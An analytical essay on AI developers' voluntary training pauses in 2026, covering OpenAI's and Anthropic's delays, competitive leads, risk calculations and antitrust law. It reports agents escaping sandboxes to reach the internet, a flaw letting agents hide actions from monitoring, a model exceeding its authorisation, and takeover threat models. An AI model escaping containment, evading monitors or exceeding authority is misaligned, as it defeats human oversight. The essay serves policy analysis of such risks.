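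During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes (the isolated systems meant to contain them) and reached the internet using mistakes in OpenAI's own settings and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the problems they had found and resumed the paused work.

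The pause was short partly because the work was well defined. Engineers could list the holes, close them and test the result with the same agents. A company waiting for interpretability would not have a similar list of problems to fix.

Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's claim that the repairs worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

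OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened. That delay is comparable to the lead of under a month that CA23 forecasts for Anthropic. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting for about three weeks after OpenAI restarted, unless it had private information.

No rival appears to have joined OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped and ten days after Amodei had publicly asked the industry to slow down. Anthropic didn't hold the model back, but the timing doesn't show that it exploited the pause, because companies prepare releases well in advance.

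OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It also complained that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as this pause was ending. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU calls it a halt to the model's rollout, but Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a public release planned for October, so customers had probably never had access to it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

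OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep the agent off the market, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and a company that sold one could face lawsuits. A developer would not have the same incentive to withhold a model that performs well while hiding a bad motive. OpenAI also continued to develop other products while withholding the agent, and by mid-November Google's newest model was being compared with one called GPT-6.2 Sol.

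### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

The most important case is Anthropic's, because the company postponed its next step in scaling and Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, lay behind the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the relevant paragraph of Amodei's essay of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January.

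He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic has not published what progress would satisfy it.

Anthropic had already told investors in its S-1, on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same decision, since the lengths of the delays are compatible and the S-1 came out just before the run's original start in November. Anthropic had postponed a run it had not yet begun, so NDTV's report that it had "paused training" was imprecise.

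In the S-1, Anthropic said it wanted stronger protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, but a month later Amodei gave both weight security and alignment as the main reasons for the delay. Anthropic may have left alignment out of the S-1 because investors expect to read about risks like theft, or it may have broadened the purpose of the delay after deciding on it.

Security against theft also protects a company's lead. If a rival stole the weights or copied the training methods, Anthropic would lose much of what it had paid for. It could therefore delay for security out of self-interest alone, and it makes sense to finish that work before pretraining, when there is no new model to steal yet. Interpretability does less to protect a developer's lead, so the delay is only weak evidence that Anthropic would wait as long for better interpretability tools.

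Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes these three teams as the ones that push the frontier forward. If so, Anthropic has moved people out of the work that makes its models more capable, which is harder to fake than an announced date.

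Anthropic also says that it:

- found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems;
- built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models;
- began replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write;
- improved its RL environments and pretraining data to make models better aligned;
- started to assess how safe and how easy to monitor a major new training method is before adopting it.

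The last of these could help interpretability indirectly. If a new method made models more capable but much harder to interpret, existing tools might stop working, and a company that checked for this first could avoid the problem.

Rojas notes that the delay does not affect the models already on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month when pretraining was supposed to start, though it is holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. During the delay, it can also keep improving its existing models with RL and developing methods for the delayed model.

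Amodei announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capability research, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone will check that it waits the full 14 days. An embedded evaluator could draw that line and check the wait, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

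### What rivals released, and what customers and investors did

Google had the best opportunity to gain from these delays. In September, it was still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google gave only selected organisations access to its most powerful new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon became widely available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon, followed on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also includes a smaller model, Hydrogen. Google released these three models in the month when Anthropic had planned to start its next pretraining run.

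Google seems to have gained ground. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon*, an Italian news report, says that Neon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on almost all benchmarks and ran up to three times as fast as Carbon at 60% of the cost. The comparison probably comes from Google, which would have chosen the benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence than an independent ranking.

Anthropic's delay cannot have caused this change. In September, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the delay, Google said Gemini 4 was nearly ready, and a pretraining run started in November would not have produced a finished model that month. If Anthropic loses its position because of the delay, the loss will show up when the next Claude model comes out later than it would have, probably well into 2027.

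Google showed some restraint in releasing its models. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that Google previewed Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders on 28 October to gather feedback and strengthen its safeguards before the wider launch. The same report says Carbon leads current security benchmarks, so Google was selling strong hacking-related abilities within two weeks of the preview. Google does not appear to have announced a training pause, even though it had disclosed in September that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May.

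Evidence about customer spending is thin, and none of it covers the pretraining delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. He considers that slow by the company's standards and says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI. The quarter includes the weeks when Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments, but he blames unpopular Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and problems with how Fable retains data. OpenAI also paused that summer, and Astra still won customers, so a two-week pause evidently need not ruin a launch.

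The share price is no more informative. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Tech Trenches gives a rise of about 7%, but that was the morning figure. It also notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy. Investors could read about the delay in the S-1 before the shares were listed, so the price probably already reflected it.

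In August, Heath suggested that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company when it announced its pause. Anthropic's shares instead rose on the day it announced a short delay. Many other things affect the price, so the rise does not prove him wrong, but it does show that a listed developer can announce a short delay without its shares falling that day.

### The dispute over whether the delay is real

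Tech Trenches makes the sceptical case most fully. Its basic objection is that Anthropic chose both dates and will decide when the work is good enough. The products that earn money this quarter came out on schedule. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its share sale and begun trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. The newsletter argues that the company first presented the delay to investors as a risk, then to the public as leadership on safety.

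The criticism about timing is weaker than it looks. Tech Trenches finds that every warning in 2026 fell near a launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic released models every few weeks and spent half the year preparing to list its shares, so almost any essay would have fallen near one or the other. Publishing the delay first in the S-1 would also have been an odd way to promote the shares, because the company warned in that filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

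A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises a more serious possibility. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some new models and may have planned to spend the next weeks on post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a product. The delay would then be a normal gap between runs. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out. To do so, the company would have had to publish its schedule from before the decision and a record of how it used its computing power afterwards.

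Another commenter replies that Anthropic has taken several costly steps besides the delay, such as moving a significant number of researchers and improving the security of its weights. A third thinks secretly continuing to race would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. More than 100 employees changed jobs as part of this effort and would notice if the work were a pretence. They might find it harder to tell whether a run had really been planned for November, because fewer people would know that.

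Anthropic can also easily afford a six-week wait, as it has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But it has roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which would make a wait of several years much more dangerous. He concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own, and that its core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. Amodei answers such doubts by pointing to the company's record of giving up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to do it.

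Anthropic very probably postponed a run and moved the staff. It is much less certain that the company waited longer than it would have anyway. Part of the six weeks could have been extra delay, for instance four weeks if the normal gap was two.

### Six cases and no comparison group

These cases show that a frontier developer can pause training for days or weeks without being legally required to, and stay at the frontier. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt even that. The cases also show that developers' leaders will accept some delay when the danger is visible inside their own company.

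These cases provide very little evidence about the effect of the delays. Measuring how far a pause sets a developer back requires comparing it with a similar developer that did not pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the same summer, and Google started from behind and was about to release a new family of models. Six cases at two companies are too few to separate the effect of a pause from everything else that was happening. The cases also don't show that anyone became safer, because a company that fixes a flaw during a pause might have fixed it almost as quickly without one.

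Outsiders also know only about the pauses that companies chose to disclose, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after most or all of it had passed. Other developers may have paused in secret, which would make restraint look rarer than it is. Some may also have seen warning signs, considered stopping and carried on without disclosing it, which would make restraint look more common than it is. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

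None of the companies has waited for long while a rival was visibly overtaking it. A one-year wait for interpretability would last almost nine times as long as Anthropic's six weeks, and the pressure to end it would probably grow each time a competitor released a better model. January will be a small test. If Anthropic finds its alignment work inadequate and extends the delay even though Google's and OpenAI's models have pulled ahead, it will be doing something no developer did in the first eleven months of 2026.

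## Estimates of how much safety a lone pause buys

A developer that pauses alone stays ahead only until a rival overtakes it. After that, the rival has the most capable model, and the pause reduces the danger only if the rival learns something from it or slows down because of it. Any estimate of how much safety a lone pause adds therefore starts with the length of the developer's lead.

### How long a leader can wait

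In a November essay quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He had a reason to make these leads sound short, since he was arguing that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, but independent measurements also suggest that they are short.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on the same day in February 2026, score 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 156.6. At the recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year, the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores equals about five weeks of progress. The uncertainty on each score is several points wide, so nobody can say with confidence which company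 was ahead. Anthropic was also holding back its Mythos model at the time, so its actual lead may have been longer than its released models suggested.

The best evidence on Chinese developers comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the strongest of these are mostly Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to outscore the earlier leader. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scores 151.6, between two American models from mid-November 2025, so it was about five months behind.

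Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models. But other measures give similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind on cyberattack tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months for the same model on a different general index.

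These figures describe rivals that can learn from a leader that is still advancing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts America's lead over China at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output. A company that paused alone would not get those extra months, since Chinese developers could keep learning from its American competitors.

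By Amodei's dates, a company would have to wait between one and eight and a half years for interpretability. A three-month lead covers a quarter of a one-year wait and about 3% of an eight-and-a-half-year wait. A 12-month lead over China would just cover the one-year wait, but an American competitor would have passed the waiting company long before then.

### What six weeks gives up

Epoch estimated the pace of progress at about 15 points a year in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and at 14 in an update of September 2026. Six weeks is about 0.115 of a year, so a company that stood completely still for that long would give up:

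- 0.115 × 14 = 1.6 points at the slower rate;
- 0.115 × 15 = 1.7 points at the faster rate.

That is slightly more than the 1.4 points that separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February, and about a fifth of the 8-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

Another way to measure the loss is by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes on half its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length doubles roughly every four months. In six weeks, or about 1.4 months, the time horizon of a rival that kept going would grow by a factor of about 1.3 (2^(1.4/4) ≈ 1.27), for example from 10 hours to 13.

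By the same arithmetic, a company that waited a year would lose 14 or 15 points and have a task horizon one-eighth as long as its rival's, so it would no longer be at the frontier.

Anthropic's six-week delay applied only to pretraining, however. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller research continues and will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller loss. The group's model of AI progress suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

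He expects a longer delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research. If the company applied the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A short wait for every model can therefore slow a company more than a single, longer postponement.

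Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days are partly answers to different questions. Amodei is thinking about a company's place in a commercial race, while Lifland is asking when AI becomes dangerous. The two are connected, though, because if Anthropic can recover nearly all the lost time, the delay hurts its competitive position little and also gives the rest of the world little extra time. The benefit would then come mainly from Anthropic's staff finishing some of the alignment and security work before the run instead of during it.

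### What happens if someone else gets there first

Anthropic's main objection to stopping alone is that someone less careful would take its place. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on competition with China up to 2028, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient in frontier models, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

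Amodei also argues that a leading company has more power to pull its competitors towards responsible practices. He admits that a company further back still has some of this influence, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

Some people who are very worried about AI accept a similar logic. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a hypothetical developer called Magma that cares only about preventing AI or human takeover, "even if advancing this goal requires dangerous actions". Others doubt the premises. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's writing about that competition to religious dogma.

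Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley put illustrative numbers on the argument. In the example, Amodei thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic moves quickly but only a 60% chance if anyone else does, so stopping unilaterally is a bad bet.

To turn this into a calculation, suppose also that each has a 50% chance of being first, and that a pause cuts the careful developer's chance to 30%. These figures are invented too. The total risk is:

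- without a pause, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%;
- with a pause that teaches the developer nothing, 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%.

The rival now contributes 28 percentage points to the total. To bring the total below 30%, the careful developer has to contribute less than 2 points, which means reducing its own risk from 20% to below about 7%. Even if the pause made its models perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 28%.

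How much the developer must cut its own risk to break even depends on what share of its chances it gives up, which is two fifths in this example. If it gave up half, it would have to remove all of its own risk, and beyond that nothing it learned about its own models could make up for the loss. A short pause is much easier to justify. If the developer's chance fell only from 50% to 48%, it would need to cut its own risk from 20% to about 19%.

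Anthropic's six-week delay probably gives up little, particularly if Lifland is right about how little time the company loses. Waiting several years for interpretability would give up almost all of a developer's chance of being first.

Nobody knows how quickly a pause reduces risk. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, holding every American company to a risk limit while staying ahead of China lowers the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. That reduction of almost half uses the whole country's lead. A company pausing alone would have a much shorter lead, but in the calculation above it would have to cut its own risk by two thirds.

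### Rivals that benefit, or are just as careful

The result changes a lot if the rival gains anything from the pause. The table keeps the invented figures and varies them.

| Case | Chance that the careful developer is first | Its own risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The pause halves its own risk | 30% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| The same, and the rival adopts some of the results | 30% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
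| The rival pauses too, and both halve their risk | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Equally careful rival, no pause | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Equally careful rival, and the pause halves the developer's own risk | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |

If the developer halves its own risk, the pause is worthwhile as long as the rival's risk falls from 40% to below about 38.6%, a very small improvement. The rival is now the likely winner, so making it safer counts for more than twice as much as making the careful developer safer by the same amount.

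In Carlsmith's terms, a company can drop out of the race and still provide safety research as a public good, probably with more resources than before. Interpretability is a good candidate for this because researchers can publish their methods. Amodei told ChinaTalk he would be happy if DeepSeek copied Anthropic's safety methods, including interpretability.

This argument has two problems. A company can publish interpretability research without pausing, as Anthropic already does, so only the extra research that the pause makes possible should count as a benefit of pausing. A rival in a hurry may also ignore the results. It might readily adopt a tool that finds faults quickly, but it would be much less likely to adopt a rule to wait until the tool finds none.

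If the careful developer waits so long that it has no chance of being first, the total risk is the rival's. On these figures, the pause makes the world safer only if it cuts the rival's risk by more than a quarter, from 40% to below 30%. A years-long pause for interpretability would have to be justified almost entirely by its effect on the rival's risk.

If the rival is just as careful, the replacement argument no longer applies, and any reduction in the developer's own risk lowers the total, whoever is more likely to win. A small difference in care matters much less than a large one. If the rival's risk were 25% instead of 40%, the careful developer would only have to cut its own risk from 20% to below about 17% to lower the total.

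By Amodei's own figures, a company that paused for a few months would fall behind another American company, most likely OpenAI or Google, rather than a Chinese one. Both have safety policies, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. Chinese models trail by 6 to 12 months, so the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a lone pause longer than that. Anthropic's case against a shorter pause depends on its being substantially safer than its American competitors, which is harder to show and which they would dispute.

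### Pausing as a signal

A pause could also lead others to stop. If a joint pause would halve both companies' risk, and pausing alone would still halve the careful developer's own risk, the careful developer needs only about a 6% chance of the rival joining to justify the pause. It needs about 21% if it learns nothing from the pause unless the rival joins, and 40% if it waits long enough to lose any chance of being first and the rival adopts none of its results.

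Lifland applies the signalling argument to governments. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

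His colleagues at the AI Futures Project were more divided in August. Some thought that slowing aggressively and immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. In the group's preferred scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, but only because the American and Chinese governments both act.

Neither Lifland nor Amodei thinks a lone company's pause could provide enough time. They disagree about how much time is needed and whether stopping first would make an agreement more likely. Amodei wrote in September that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers would have had little to do with the time, but that today's models are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

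There is little evidence that one developer's pause makes others pause. No rival appears to have joined OpenAI's pause in September. According to UA.News, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which is a policy proposal rather than a matching delay.

Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that a company can also influence its rivals indirectly. If it behaves much more responsibly than they do, regulators have a reason to go after them, and the threat of legislation can improve their behaviour even if no law follows. He did not think this could work between the United States and China, which have no common authority.

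Chinese observers may also read the signal differently than its sender intends. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's proposal for a pause as conditional on frontier laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification, and as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work, cybersecurity positioning and policy advocacy. A conditional proposal is easy to dismiss as positioning because it commits a company to nothing until others accept it. A pause in which Anthropic visibly lost its lead would be more convincing, though Chinese officials might still suspect that the company had only rearranged its schedule, as some American commentators suspected in November.

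An interpretability condition is an awkward way to send this signal. Lifland's pause is reversible because he would resume if nobody followed. A company that had promised to wait until its tools passed a test could not resume for that reason without breaking its promise, unless the promise included an escape clause. That clause would weaken the signal, since everyone would know that the pause might end as soon as it became expensive.

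### When to spend a lead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has worked on plans for different levels of political will and lengths of lead. Timewell summarises the versions in *AI 2040* with Plan A as a deal between the United States and China, Plan B as sabotaging China, Plan C as spending some of the lead on safety, Plan D as racing at full speed, and Plan S as an indefinite halt. Plan C is closest to the position of a careful company acting alone.

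In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and a co-author advise a company under Plan C, which they assume is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. They think it should keep scaling until its AI systems would be capable enough to take over AI research and safety work if they were also trustworthy. It should then pause and spend most of its lead making those systems trustworthy. They advise saving the rest of the lead so that the systems still have time to proceed safely after they take over.

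The reason for waiting until then is that a paused month is worth more when AI systems can do most of the research. The AI Futures Project agrees that time is more valuable late in the process, because the danger is greater and the AI systems are more useful. This is a serious objection to an interpretability condition that takes effect early. A company that can pause for three months could use them up on current models, whose help with open-ended interpretability research is still limited, and have none left when each month might achieve far more.

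A company that keeps scaling may have systems it cannot control by the time it plans to stop. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some of this risk in exchange for more time later. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a company that saves its lead for later may use it too late.

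Greenblatt and his co-author would stop earlier if the company had an unusually large lead. They would also slow down earlier if its security were bad and Chinese progress depended mainly on stolen models and methods, because the followers would then slow down too and the company would lose almost none of its lead. But the advice assumes good coordination among American companies, so it doesn't help a company pausing alone.

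They write that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, because a lead of this length is too short to do the work properly.

They also consider a more drastic option, which they call "self immolation". The company stops scaling, lets its rivals overtake it, puts all its resources into safety research and passes the results on to whoever ends up in front. A strict interpretability condition would require something very close to this. They think it would send a costly signal to governments and competitors, and that hindsight may show it to have been the morally right choice. But they say rivals might well fail to use the exported methods successfully, though they warn that this argument could be self-serving. They also think the option is very unlikely to be politically feasible, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

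### What builds up during a pause

Another objection is that chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, so capabilities jump when it ends. Carlsmith worries that this "overhang" could harm a society that has not adapted to the built-up progress. The AI Futures Project calls idle computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff in capabilities if an international agreement collapsed.

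This objection is much stronger against a worldwide halt than against one company's pause. If only Anthropic stops, its rivals keep using their chips and releasing models, so the world doesn't face a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Anthropic can also use most of its chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project considers the problem less important even when every company in one country pauses.

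But the objection still applies within the company. Its researchers keep finding better methods, and it may generate training data in advance and receive more chips. Lifland's estimate of two to three days for a six-week delay implies that Anthropic would recover almost all the lost progress soon after resuming training.

That could undermine the interpretability condition itself. The invented clause in the opening section limits computing power but not improvements in data and methods. After a two-year pause, the next model could include two years of such improvements, and would differ much more than an ordinary successor from the model on which the tools passed their test. A careful drafter would therefore require the company to scale up in small steps after the pause and repeat the test at each one. This would delay the company further when it was already behind.

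## Whether the condition has to come from law or agreement

The longer the wait for interpretability, the more rivals the condition has to bind. If a company waits several months, the condition has to bind at least OpenAI and Google, and if it waits more than about a year, Chinese developers as well. If Amodei's dates for interpretability are right, a condition that covered only American companies might be enough at the short end of his range but would fail for the rest of it.

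Whether an arrangement can do this depends on who it covers, who judges compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, and whether foreign rivals can ignore it.

### Promises that depend on others joining

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a slowdown if other frontier developers verifiably joined it. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which Clark reprinted. Its main request, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

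| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who judges compliance | Cost of a breach | Can foreign rivals ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer | Nobody until rivals join | Depends on the verification they agree | None yet | Yes, and their refusal could prevent a slowdown |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Nobody | Nobody | None | Yes |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | The companies and their auditors | Embarrassment | Yes |
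| Embedded evaluators | Companies that admit them | The evaluators | Embarrassment, or the evaluators leaving | Yes |

None of these requires anyone to wait for interpretability or anything else. The letter's signatories could not commit their employers, and they asked only for the means to slow down.

The accord may gain a little legal weight indirectly. On 3 December, the Department of Justice issued a memo on how companies should handle AI under existing law. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo cites the accord on the need for rigorous internal controls. Prosecutors might therefore ask why a company that signed the accord lacked such controls. But the department also wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, so it is very unlikely to tell a developer when it may scale.

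Embedded evaluators are the most useful item in the table, because a reciprocal commitment needs someone to check it. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors bank regulators station inside large banks. In November, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Under the invented interpretability clause in the opening section, an embedded evaluator could choose the faults to plant, make sure nobody leaked them, count how many times the company repeated the test before it passed, and check that no large training run had started in the meantime. An occasional reviewer could not do these things.

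Each company would still have to let the evaluators tell its rivals' management what they had found. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, because an AI auditor's memory can be wiped after it reports its conclusion. Two companies might let the same AI auditor read their secrets if they trusted it to reveal only whether each had kept its promise. They would also have to trust its judgement, but in the experiments on hidden motives, AI auditors missed far more than they caught.

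A developer that admitted evaluators voluntarily can dismiss them, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. This is one of the reasons Amodei wants governments to require evaluators.

### The legal risk of agreeing to slow down

Competition law does not prevent a developer from deciding alone to wait, but agreeing with a rival to wait is much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

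A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as automatically illegal, because it limits how quickly competitors bring out better products. Even a compelling safety argument would then probably not make it legal. The firm notes that how companies frame the agreement matters a lot. A pact to slow capabilities together looks much worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

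Two developers could therefore probably share interpretability methods, and even design a common test for hidden faults, if each decided for itself what to do when its model failed. If each promised the other not to start a larger run until its model passed, they would have an agreement to hold back output. In the game-theoretic models, a promise to wait is usually more useful when it depends on the rival waiting too, but that dependence creates the legal problem.

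Making the offer in public does not remove the antitrust risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, for inviting its main rival on an earnings call to stop competing on price, even though the rival had not agreed to anything. A public offer to wait for better safety tools would be a much less attractive target, but a listed company's lawyers would still worry about it.

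Antitrust specialists disagree about how much legal risk an agreement to slow down carries. Clubic's French news report *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes several of them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their position by talking about slowing down, since competition economists look at output before motives. He thinks they should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

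Clubic also describes a European case relevant to any shared standard. Several carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Developers that adopted a common interpretability test would have to leave each other free to do more than it requires.

### What officials have said

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The officials who would have to grant it mostly responded coolly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

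Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, was more open. He said the department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. As of mid-September, nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

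The 2014 guidance Woodward had in mind reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that it doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are much closer to what competitors are forbidden to agree on. Updated guidance on the same model would let developers warn each other about a dangerous behaviour found through interpretability, but it probably wouldn't let them agree to stop training because of it.

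Two former enforcers think no exemption is necessary. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about the need for a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But he was talking about safety conversations, which are much easier to defend than a joint halt.

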